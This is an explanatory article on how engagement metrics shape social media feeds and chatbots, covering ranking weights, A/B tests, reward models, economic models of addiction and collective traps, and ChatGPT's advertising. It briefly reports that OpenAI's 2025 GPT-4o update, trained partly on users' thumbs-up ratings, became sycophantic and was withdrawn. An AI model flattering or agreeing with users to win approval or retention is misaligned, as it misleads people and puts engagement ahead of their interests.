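# Engagement Metrics: Why Known Harms Persisted on Social Media and Whether Chatbots Repeat Them

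## How products are tuned to engagement

Engagement metrics measure how people use a digital product, such as how often they open it, what they click, how many messages they send, and how many minutes they stay. Social media companies use these metrics to decide which posts each person sees and which product changes to make. Some kept doing this after their own researchers had linked the practice to harm, and the makers of chatbots such as ChatGPT now track some of the same metrics. The methods for turning these metrics into product decisions are fairly simple, and companies have published a good deal about them.

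### What companies measure

Engagement means observed use, so an hour someone enjoyed counts the same as an hour they regretted. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time. If 1,000 people open an app on Monday and 400 of them return on Tuesday, next-day retention is 40%. Daily active users are the people who use the product on a given day. Their number grows when new people join or when existing users come back on more days.

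To find out whether a change raises any of these numbers, a company runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares them with users of the old one. Since only chance decides who gets which version, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. The launch criterion is the result a new version must reach in these tests before the company releases it. A guardrail metric is one that the company does not try to raise but that can block a release if it worsens, such as the app's crash rate.

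Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who wrote a 2023 guide to recommendation algorithms for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives a practical reason for relying on engagement. A company may care about advertising revenue, contented users or even civic goals, but these are little help to a program choosing which post to show someone, because nobody has a good way to trace how that choice affects them months later. Clicks and replies can be measured immediately for every post, so companies use them as a proxy for the larger goals, and the people who build feeds know that they are a proxy.

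The preferred proxy has changed over the years. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. Misleading and sexualized thumbnails spread, and the company switched to expected watch time. In 2018, Facebook moved to a weighted mix of likes, reactions, comments and reshares, which it called Meaningful Social Interactions. Netflix's early system predicted how many stars a viewer would give a film, a measure of opinion rather than use. Netflix later replaced it with a more complex approach.

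### How a feed ranks posts

*Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes how a feed system gathers candidate posts, ranks them, and then adjusts the list, for instance to keep one author from filling it. The ranking matters because people rarely reach the end of their feeds. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in theirs.

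Ranking works by giving every post a number, the ranking score. A model that has learned from past behavior estimates how likely this particular reader is to like the post, reply to it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

ranking score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

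Signs of displeasure, such as tapping "not interested", carry negative weights.

Suppose a feed has two posts to place for one reader, one explaining how to fix a dripping tap and the other sneering at cyclists. The probabilities below are invented.

| Post | Like | Reply | "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap repair | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Sneer at cyclists | 8% | 6% | 4% |

Let a like weigh 1, a reply 10 and a "not interested" −5. The repair post scores 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.25. The sneer scores 0.08 + 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.48 and goes on top, although the reader is less likely to like it and more likely to want it gone. Two other sets of weights reverse the order:

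| Weights: like, reply, "not interested" | Tap repair | Sneer at cyclists | On top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, −5 | 0.25 | 0.48 | Sneer |
| 1, 3, −5 | 0.18 | 0.06 | Tap repair |
| 1, 10, −20 | 0.10 | −0.12 | Tap repair |

The posts and the reader are the same in every row. With the penalty held at −5, the sneer ranks higher whenever a reply counts for more than 5.4 likes.

Real weights of this kind are public for one large platform, X (formerly Twitter), which describes its score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities. X published the weights in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that traces the August code with the help of AI, counts about sixty predicted actions for each post. It reports that a reply weighs ten times as much as a like, and copying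 the link forty times as much as a like. Twitter gave replies even more weight relative to likes in 2023. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics discusses a file that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found in the code Twitter released that year. The file made a reply worth 27 retweets and a like worth half a retweet, so one reply counted as much as 54 likes.

The weights in X's code multiply predictions about what a single reader will do, not counts of what other people have done. A report of abuse has a weight of −234 and a like has 0.5, but this doesn't mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as many people concluded. The weights also make up for rarity. Hardly anyone reports a post, so the predicted probability is tiny and needs a large multiplier to affect the order of posts. A large weight is therefore not proof that a company values the action highly.

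Companies also keep adjusting the weights. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code with an AI model, reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* notes that the weight on a like also rose over that time, to 0.708. Only the ratio between weights affects the order of posts, so the penalty fell slightly, from about 86 likes to 79. Both readings of the code are the work of individuals, but they agree where they overlap, for instance on the −234. Mick points out that at least one switch is missing from the public version, so outsiders cannot be sure exactly what runs.

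Which actions a formula counts matters as much as how it weights them. In a 2023 comment on Twitter's formula, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan welcomed the fact that it apparently did not predict whether users would pause on a post. People pause on posts they would never endorse, and a feed that rewards pausing will show them more of those posts. By August 2026, X's code did include viewing time, at a low weight of 0.004 per second.

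After adding up a post's score, X adjusts it. It multiplies the score of an author's second post in the same feed by 0.625 and the third by 0.4375, and it cuts the scores of posts from accounts the reader does not follow by a quarter. These rules are design choices. DiResta and Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, run MySky, a feed on the social network Bluesky that lets users set the weights on "engaging" and "constructive" with sliders. More than 60,000 people use the feed daily.

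### How companies tune a chatbot

A chatbot writes its own replies instead of sorting posts, so tuning it means changing the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. (Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.) Engineers start with a model trained to predict text and train it further on examples of ideal replies. They then need a signal that shows which of the model's own replies are better.

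The usual raw material is preference data. People see two replies to the same message and pick one. From many such choices engineers train a reward model, which gives any reply a score *r*. In the standard version, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a reply's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. In the last stage, called reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

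OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. They cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them. The company says that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's behavior. The weighting is applied during training, so no weighted sum is visible in the finished chatbot. A feed's operator can reorder everyone's posts by changing one number in a settings file, but a chatbot's developer who wants to undo a weighting usually has to train the model again or go back to an older version.

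OpenAI tests each finished candidate model on fixed sets of questions, has in-house experts try it in conversation, and runs safety checks. It then gives the model to a small share of users in an A/B test and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

Engineers cannot use engagement directly in this kind of training because nobody can calculate how a tiny change inside the model would alter next week's visits. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's engineers use reward models as a proxy for engagement and check the result in seven-day A/B tests.

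### Trained on, selected by, given as a target

A metric can therefore get into a product at different points, and it matters which.

*Trained on* describes a system whose training rewards the metric itself or a model's prediction of it. This is the strongest form of tuning because every update pushes the system toward whatever raises the metric, including behaviors that no engineer intended or noticed. A feed that ranks posts by predicted replies also counts, since its model learns from past replies and its formula puts the posts most likely to draw new ones at the top.

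A version of a product is *selected by* a metric when it reaches the public because it did well on that metric. Engineers may have built it for a different reason, such as improving answers to science questions, but the company keeps whichever version scores better in the test. Each test only chooses between finished versions, so it influences the product much less than training does, but the effects add up. Twenty launches that each raise retention by 1% raise it by 22% in total, if the gains last.

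A metric is *given as a target* when executives set it as a goal for managers. A team that has to raise daily active users by spring will look for features, notifications and model changes that do so, and will argue for them in meetings.

OpenAI provided an example of each in 2025. In April, an update to its GPT-4o model added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the company trained on approval of individual replies, not on whether users came back the next day. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, cites four employees who said the version that won the A/B tests was one that users preferred and were more likely to return to daily, which means the company selected it partly for retention. OpenAI's own account lists usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure, but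 says of this test only that users seemed to like the model. The article also reports that an October memo to staff set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

Public statements tend to blur these differences. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks as measures of success, but says the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Paying attention could mean any of the three, or only monitoring the figures. A company that truthfully denies training its chatbot on engagement may still choose between versions by retention, or pay managers to raise it.

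### An invented launch decision

Suppose 10 million people open a chatbot on a typical day. Its maker tests a new version, B, that ends each reply with an inviting question. It gives B to 500,000 randomly chosen users and compares them with 500,000 who keep the current version, A. The next day, 40.0% of the users on A and 40.4% of those on B come back, a relative increase of 1%. Chance typically produces differences of about 0.1 percentage points in groups this large, so it is unlikely to explain the gain. Across the whole service, B would bring back an extra 40,000 people the next day.

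Two weeks later the company sends a survey, and 2,000 people in each group answer. On version A, 70% say they are satisfied with the chatbot, compared with 68% on version B. This two-point drop is five times the gain in return rate, but with so few answers, chance typically produces differences of about 1.5 points. The true effect could range from a fall of nearly five points to a small rise. To be as sure about satisfaction as it already is about return, the company would need about 17,000 answers from each group. Even then, the survey might miss the people version B annoyed most, if they had stopped using the chatbot and didn't answer.

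Whether B ships depends on rules the company wrote beforehand. If the launch criterion is higher next-day retention and there is no guardrail, B ships before the company runs the survey. B would also pass a guardrail that blocks any version with a statistically clear fall in satisfaction, because a two-point fall is not clear at this sample size. The company could instead require good evidence that satisfaction has dropped by no more than one point. That rule would stop B, but with only 2,000 answers per group it would also stop most harmless versions. A product team would soon want to remove the rule, or would have to pay for much larger surveys.

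OpenAI made a similar decision in April 2025. A/B tests of its GPT-4o update had good results, but some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. The company launched the update anyway, began withdrawing it three days later, and called the launch a mistake. It has since committed to blocking releases based on such impressions, even when A/B results are good.

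## Economic models of why a harmful metric survives

Engagement has an advantage in launch decisions like the hypothetical one above because a company can measure return visits precisely but satisfaction only roughly. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several other reasons a company might keep tuning a product to engagement even when this hurts users. These reasons involve users, who may do things they don't want to do, as well as the company's managers, source of revenue and rivals.

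### When more use means less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that engagement can mislead even a well-meaning company. They imagine a platform that wants to make its users happy and has no other goal, but can observe only their behavior. It is like a party host who sees guests emptying a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although some of them wish the chips would go away.

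People in this model have both impulses and considered preferences. If an item in the feed triggers an impulse to see more, the person moves on to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise the person thinks about whether to stay. The researchers judge welfare, meaning how well off someone is, by the considered preferences. Four numbers describe a visit:

- *v* is the average value of an item while the person still wants to be there.
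- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could do in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the person still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue.

A visit begins with a stretch that the person wants. It lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Then comes a stretch that only impulse keeps going. It lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs the person W in lost time and gives nothing back. Together:

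items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table applies these formulas to four invented feeds, with W set to 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Better | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Compulsive | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |

All three changes raise use from 2 items to 5, so a company that looks only at average use cannot tell them apart. The better feed more than doubles welfare. The padded feed lowers welfare because people need longer to get what they came for, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one. The compulsive feed cuts welfare by three quarters. If the company raises *p* further, to 0.8, use reaches 6 and welfare falls to zero. Beyond that point the person stops visiting. A company that keeps raising *p* to increase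 use will therefore stop just short of driving people away, when they gain almost nothing from the product.

Maximizing use comes close to maximizing welfare if little of the content triggers impulses and all of it is about equally valuable. A company can find out whether it is in this situation by surveying people after short and long visits. Satisfaction should eventually fall as visits get longer if *p* is larger than *q*, and eventually rise if *q* is larger. Breaks in the feed provide another test, since people who leave as soon as a break appears were probably staying on impulse.

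Another warning sign is that fewer people open the app while those who do stay longer. Return visits therefore look like a safer measure than minutes, provided that, as the model assumes, people decide deliberately whether to visit and correctly foresee how the visit will go. Either assumption may not hold when people come back out of habit or because everyone they know is there.

### Habit and self-control

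Economists define addiction as habit formation, in which use today increases demand tomorrow, combined with a self-control problem, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured both in an experiment that began in spring 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. An app on their Android phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

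In the model behind the experiment, people carry a stock of habit from one three-week period to the next:

next habit = ρ × (current habit + current use)

The number ρ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that habits fade more slowly. Temptation makes people value an hour of use more in the moment than they do when planning ahead. Habit alone need not be harmful, since it may reflect learning or friendships that make a product more useful. If both habit and temptation are at work, use should stay lower even after a temporary reason to cut back has ended, and people should want tools that limit their use.

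To test for habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. This group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. To test self-control, the researchers offered 60% of participants an optional tool for setting daily time limits. Of these, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Among everyone offered the tool, use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, although about half of that time moved to other apps. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

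The payments allow the effect of temptation to be expressed in dollars. A charge of $2.50 an hour lowered use by 56 minutes a day, which implies that a charge of about $2.68 would lower it by a full hour. In their first three weeks, the limits lowered use by 24 minutes a day, as much as a charge of about $1.09 an hour would. Because less use now also weakens the habit later, the researchers estimate that use without temptation would eventually settle 48 minutes a day lower, a drop of 31% from the 153 minutes that participants spent on these apps.

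Habit also affects a company's test results. Allcott and colleagues estimate that an extra minute of daily use in one three-week period leads to about 20 extra seconds a day in the next. A feature that tempts people into extra use will therefore tend to raise their later use too, which may count as success in a retention test.

Under the model, the effect of the limits should have grown as old habits faded, but it shrank slightly, perhaps because participants lost motivation to use the tool. The study also used volunteers during the first months of the pandemic, and its surveys walked them through setting limits, so a tool hidden in a settings menu would probably have less effect. However, the estimated share of use due to self-control problems rises when the researchers adjust their sample to resemble American adults.

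The experiment also casts doubt on whether people choose their visits with good foresight. Participants learned of the payments three weeks ahead and correctly predicted that a cut in use would persist, yet they hardly cut back early to make the paid weeks easier. Participants with neither payments nor limits repeatedly underestimated their future use by about 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

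*Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) applies the theory to short videos. It reports severe addiction patterns in large-scale user data and presents a simulator that can help find feeds that reduce them, for instance by varying the content more. The paper adds that companies could use the same simulator for growth. Similar videos tire people out, and in the earlier account, pushing people too far makes them quit. A company that could predict that limit could adjust its feed to stay below it and keep people coming back.

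### Products people wish did not exist

Someone with perfect self-control may still use a product because others do, even though they would prefer that nobody used it. Economists call this a collective trap. A student, for example, may stay on Instagram because leaving while everyone else stays could mean missing invitations and jokes.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for such traps in experiments with college students and real money. Researchers usually value a free product by asking how much people would have to be paid to give it up. Because everyone else would keep using the product, the amount may include compensation for being left out. The researchers therefore also asked students about giving it up at the same time as the other students. TikTok and Instagram had positive value by the usual measure but negative value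 once the effects on non-users were counted.

The working-paper version by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) puts the payment that users wanted for leaving alone for four weeks at $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. To have everyone leave, themselves included, users were willing to pay $28 and $10. If a single student held the average views on TikTok, the values would look like this:

| Situation | Value compared with nobody using TikTok |
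|---|---|
| Everyone uses it | −$28 |
| Everyone except this student uses it | −$87 |
| Nobody uses it | $0 |

The student is $59 better off using TikTok than being the only one without it, so they keep using it. The company counts them as a loyal daily user, but return visits don't measure the $28.

The theory predicts that people will accept joint restrictions that they would not adopt alone. One example is Wait Until 8th, an American campaign in which parents promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families from the same grade and school have signed, and over 145,000 families have joined. The dollar figures call for more caution because they come from students, who may depend on these apps socially more than older people do, and because they concern a mass departure that few of those students had experienced.

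Traps and habits can also strengthen each other. In *Digital addiction*, an update of their earlier work, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out that one person's overuse makes a platform livelier and harder for others to leave, so they use it more and form habits of their own. The earlier estimate of 31% does not include this effect.

### What managers reward

Inside a company, executives set goals and other people carry them out. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which one part is easy to measure and another is not. One of their examples is a teacher who is supposed to teach basic skills, which appear in test scores, as well as curiosity and creative thinking, which don't. If both draw on the same time and energy, a bonus for test scores will take effort away from teaching curiosity and creative thinking.

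When the measure is accurate, their formula for the best bonus comes down to:

best bonus rate = B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ is what a little more effort on the measured task is worth to the employer, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. For each unit of effort added to the measured task, the worker withdraws k units from the unmeasured one. Suppose B₁ is 10 and k is 0.5. If B₂ is 8, the best bonus rate is 6. If B₂ is 20, the best rate is zero, so the employer should pay no bonus even though the measured task is valuable and the measure is perfect. This assumes that people do some good work without a bonus, which is plausible for most teachers and engineers.

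For a product team, daily active users correspond to the test score, and the product's effect on people's lives a year later corresponds to creative thinking. The goal OpenAI set in October 2025, a 5% rise in daily active users, would work like the teacher's bonus if pay or promotion depended on it. The theory predicts that a stronger engagement goal will worsen whatever the goal leaves out, even if the team cares about users.

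Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss remedies, such as giving the measurable tasks to one person and the others to someone else, or restricting what people do instead of rewarding them. A guardrail metric is one such restriction. Separating the tasks would be harder. A company can make a team without growth goals responsible for user welfare, but each launch affects both growth and welfare, so somebody still has to decide which matters more.

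This model explains why teams neglect what nobody measures, but not why executives choose engagement goals. By the same formula, executives who valued users' welfare highly would weaken the engagement goal or drop it. If they keep a strong one, they may not have noticed the trade-off, or welfare may add too little to profit to matter to them. How much welfare adds to profit depends on how the company makes money and what its rivals do.

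### Who pays for the product

A company that earns its money from advertising benefits when users spend more time on its platform, because it can show them more ads. In *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2024) argue that funding a platform this way can hurt even users who aren't misled by the ads. In their model, a platform offers plans that mix entertainment with ads. Some users judge the ads correctly, while others, whom they call naïve, overestimate how informative the ads are.

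In an invented example, a seller has 100 possible customers for a gadget that costs nothing to make. It is worth $10 to each of 50 naïve customers and $14 to each of 50 sophisticated ones. Without ads, the best price is $10, because selling to everyone brings in $1,000, while selling only to the sophisticated group at $14 brings in $700. If ads convince the naïve group that the gadget is worth $14, the seller can charge everyone $14 and bring in $1,400. The naïve customers then pay $4 more than the gadget is worth to them, and the sophisticated ones lose the $4 they would have saved at the lower price. The seller can pay the platform up to $400 for the ads.

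Acemoglu and colleagues find that both groups are worse off when the platform earns its money from ads than when it charges a subscription. The losses grow if the platform can sort the two groups into different plans. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem, because digital ads also make firms and platforms compete less. A tax on digital ads can help. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025) keep the main result in a revised version. If they are right, the tax should reduce both the number of ads and the prices of heavily advertised products.

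The argument depends on how many users are naïve and how wrong they are, and the model does not estimate either. Subscriptions also exclude people who cannot pay. Companies that sell them, including chatbot companies, still have an interest in engagement because people tend to cancel services they no longer use.

### Why one company does not stop alone

Suppose executives know that engagement tuning harms users and would like to stop. Their rivals may make this expensive. Imagine two companies that each earn $10 billion a year when both tune their products to satisfaction. A company that tunes to engagement while its rival does not draws away users' time worth $3 billion. Engagement tuning also costs the company that does it $1 billion, in lawsuits, damage to its reputation and users who burn out. These are the resulting profits in billions of dollars:

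| | B keeps engagement | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps engagement** | A: 9, B: 9 | A: 12, B: 7 |
| **A drops it** | A: 7, B: 12 | A: 10, B: 10 |

A earns $2 billion more by keeping the engagement metric, whether B drops it ($12 billion versus $10 billion) or keeps it ($9 billion versus $7 billion). The same holds for B, so both keep it and earn $9 billion each, although each would earn $10 billion if both dropped it.

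In general, a company in this position keeps tuning for engagement as long as the business it takes from its rival, or avoids losing to it, is worth more than the tuning costs. To make one company stop alone, a court or regulator would have to raise that cost above $3 billion. Users' own losses would enter the table only if someone made the companies pay for them.

The table also assumes that the total time people spend on the two products stays the same. Suppose instead that engagement tuning also takes time from sleep, work or friends, and that this earns each company that does it another $2 billion. Both companies then earn $11 billion if both keep the metric and $10 billion if both drop it, so they have no reason to stop together. Companies should therefore welcome a rule that binds everyone if total time is fixed, but fight it if tuning increases total time in this way.

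Ichihashi and Kim model this contest more fully in *Addictive Platforms* (2023). In their model, a company can make its service more addictive, which makes joining less worthwhile but each further minute harder to resist. When attention is scarce, more competition can lower quality because companies try to take minutes from one another. Culverhouse, Kim's business school, gives intrusive notifications as an example in *How Does Competition Interact with Addictive Social Media Platforms and Their Users?* A cap on use can make services less addictive, since companies have less reason to compete for minutes that people are not allowed to spend.

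In *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025), one of two competing ad-funded platforms eventually wins the whole market, and the other's profit falls to zero. With no rival left, the winner could no longer gain the $3 billion of captured business shown in the table, and engagement tuning would be profitable only if it took time from the rest of users' lives. But users would also have no other platform to move to, so a monopoly is not clearly an improvement. The paper suggests that subscriptions might prevent this outcome, because ads would then drive away fewer of the people who contribute good content.

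*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) gives more reason to hope that competition helps users. It studies users who can draw on several platforms at once, and it separates the gain from wider choice from the distortion caused when platforms slant their reports about what they offer. If nobody checks how credible these reports are, all platforms may slant them as strongly as possible, since none can do better by changing course alone. This equilibrium is weaker than the one in the table, because a platform may lose nothing by changing course, and the paper does not claim that platforms would end up there. Whether competition helps users therefore depends partly on whether someone checks the reports.

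### The objection that people choose freely

People use these apps voluntarily, and most would want a good deal of money to give them up. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) asked 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X how much money they would accept to leave a platform for a month. They made some of the offers real to give people a reason to answer honestly. The averages ranged from $78 for X to $101 for Facebook. Over a year, each platform gives Americans between $53 billion and $215 billion in consumer surplus, which is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

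Allcott and colleagues estimate the losses from poor self-control at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $80 a year. That is small compared with the roughly $1,200 a year that Facebook alone is worth to its average user. The losses total about $20.3 billion a year across the United States, but the researchers note that people can use a product more than they would like and still get a lot out of it. On these figures, it is hard to argue that social media does adults more harm than good.

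But a product can be worth having and still be worse than it was. In the first table of this section, a person's welfare falls from 4 to 1 when the company switches to the compulsive feed. They would still freely choose that feed over nothing, and the old version is no longer available. People's free choice to use the current product shows that they prefer it to none, but not that tuning it to engagement made it better.

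A product's average value is also a poor guide to the value of the last hour spent on it. Participants in the 2020 experiment gave up 39% of their use for $2.50 an hour, so those hours cannot have been worth much to them. This partly supports the objection, because wasting an hour worth little is a small loss, which is why the $20.3 billion estimate is not higher. However, the estimate leaves out the effects of one person's use on others and any long-term effects of habit on well-being, and the experiment included nobody under 18.

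Collective traps are a more serious problem for the objection. Aral and colleagues measured how much people would want to be paid to leave a platform while others stayed, and someone in a trap would also name a high price. They found that people's own connections account for only 8% to 24% of a platform's value, which makes it less likely that people stay mainly to keep in touch with particular friends. But people could still lose a lot by missing what everyone else is talking about. Bursztyn and colleagues asked the more relevant question, but only of students, and nobody has yet asked it of a representative sample of adults.

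Self-control problems also affected participants in the 2020 experiment to very different degrees, adding less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how long they used their phones, and the objection may be right for them. About 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. The paid reduction in use improved well-being slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. It had no clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

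Allcott and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether free choice is a good defense of an individual feature. A feature is merely engaging if people choosing in advance would want it, and addictive if they would rather not have it but use it anyway when it is available. Companies could test this by letting people choose today which features they will have tomorrow. In the experiment, changes people made to their time limits likewise took effect only the next day.

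## How chatbots earn money and what that rewards

A social media company pays almost nothing to show someone one more post, but a chatbot company pays for computing every time its model writes a reply. An extra hour of use can therefore lose the chatbot company money, depending on how it charges.

### What one more hour is worth

Many chatbot companies charge a flat monthly subscription. Software developers and other businesses usually pay by use, meaning by how much text the model reads and writes for them. Free versions may carry advertising. Companion chatbots, which people use as a friend, partner or character, may sell extras inside the app, such as voice calls or new outfits for the character. In each case, the company's monthly profit from one person is roughly:

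profit = monthly fee + (revenue per hour − computing cost per hour) × hours of use

The table applies this to a light user, who chats for 10 hours a month, and a heavy user, who chats for 120. All prices are invented, and an hour of chat costs the company $0.20 in computing.

| How the company charges | Profit from light user | Profit from heavy user | Value of one more hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription, $20 a month | $18 | −$4 | −$0.20 |
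| Billing by use, $0.50 an hour | $3 | $36 | $0.30 |
| Advertising, $0.30 an hour | $1 | $12 | $0.10 |
| Companion purchases, $0.60 an hour | $4 | $48 | $0.40 |

The subscription company loses money on anyone who chats for more than 100 hours. The other three companies would earn the most from these heavy users.

Combining subscriptions with ads can reverse the incentive. A company that charges $8 a month and also shows ads would earn $9 from the light user and $20 from the heavy one, so it would again want people to stay longer. The incentive also depends on computing costs. If a more powerful model raises them to $0.40 an hour, the advertising company loses $0.10 on every hour of use. If they fall to $0.02, it earns $0.28 an hour, while the time people spend hardly affects the subscription company's profit.

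A company that bills by use earns more when customers ask more questions and when its model writes 500 words where 100 would do. But business customers see the bill and can compare it with a rival's. In a companion app, the $0.60 is an average, which may combine a few people who spend hundreds of dollars with many who spend nothing. The company would then earn the most from the people most attached to its characters.

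### Why return visits pay under every model

A flat subscription fee discourages long use, which adds computing costs, but rewards any use that keeps people subscribed. If 10% of light users cancel each month, they stay for 10 months on average and bring in $180 each. If only 5% cancel, they stay for 20 months and bring in $360. If a new feature achieved this by getting people to chat for two more hours a month, the extra computing would cost $0.40 per subscriber each month, and each subscriber would still be worth $352.

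The exception is the heavy user who costs the company more than they pay. The company can limit their use or sell them a more expensive plan. On a $60 plan, the same 120 hours would earn the company $36 a month, so even a subscription company can profit from heavy use that leads to upgrades.

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion and its paying subscribers at 100 million, so eleven in twelve users don't pay. Suppose a light user on a free plan without ads costs the company $2 a month and has a 5% chance of eventually becoming a subscriber worth $180. That chance is worth $9, which covers four and a half months of free use. People who keep coming back also supply ratings and conversations that a company can use to train its models or choose ads.

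Investors give chatbot companies another reason to keep free users. OpenAI is trying to raise $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). The valuation is about 25 times its current annual revenue, so investors would be paying mainly for future income, which is more believable if the company has a large, loyal audience.

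On December 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that "time-discounted revenue" would replace weekly users as the company's most important metric. This is expected future revenue converted into today's money. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $110 expected next year counts as $100 now. Brockman called weekly users a proxy that needs "a second step to turn into revenue". The change makes free use that leads to no sale less attractive to OpenAI, but it does not make retention less valuable, because a customer's future payments count only if the customer is likely to stay. Constantin reports that OpenAI still plans to increase its weekly users.

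### Advertising comes to ChatGPT

In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) cites this remark alongside the company's projected losses. Altman also described ads as a last resort. *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had burned through about $8 billion of cash in a single year by the time it announced ads.

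The announcement, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), came on January 16 with five principles:

- Advertising serves the company's mission by making AI more accessible.
- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.
- Advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI does not sell them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalization, and there will always be a way to avoid ads.
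- OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue.

The last principle concerns time, not return visits, so OpenAI could keep it and still select models by retention.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, for adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the system picks ads by matching advertisers' offers with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit below the answer. OpenAI keeps ads away from accounts it believes belong to minors and from topics such as health, mental health and politics. People on the free plan can turn off ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

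These rules affect how much an hour of use earns. A user may see several ads in an hour spent planning a new kitchen but should see none in an hour spent talking about loneliness, which still costs money to serve. Revenue also depends on how advertisers pay. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most campaigns now use bids based on clicks or on outcomes such as a purchase. If advertisers pay only for clicks, ads that the user ignores earn nothing.

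ChatGPT's ads therefore reward long sessions less than a video feed's ads do. They reward OpenAI when people bring their buying decisions to ChatGPT, which requires frequent visits and a good deal of trust. An hour of chat without ads may still help OpenAI, because past chats can guide which ads it shows later.

### Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, who had worked at OpenAI for two years on how to build and price its models, quit on the day the test began. Her New York Times essay was titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit," according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

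In the essay, which DT Next reprinted, Hitzig argues that ads drawing on what people have told ChatGPT could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to detect. People have told it about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, she says, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. She does not object to advertising itself. She expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles but doubted that later ones would, because advertising revenue would give the company strong reasons to override them. She points out that Facebook once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then dropped both under pressure from a business that rewarded engagement.

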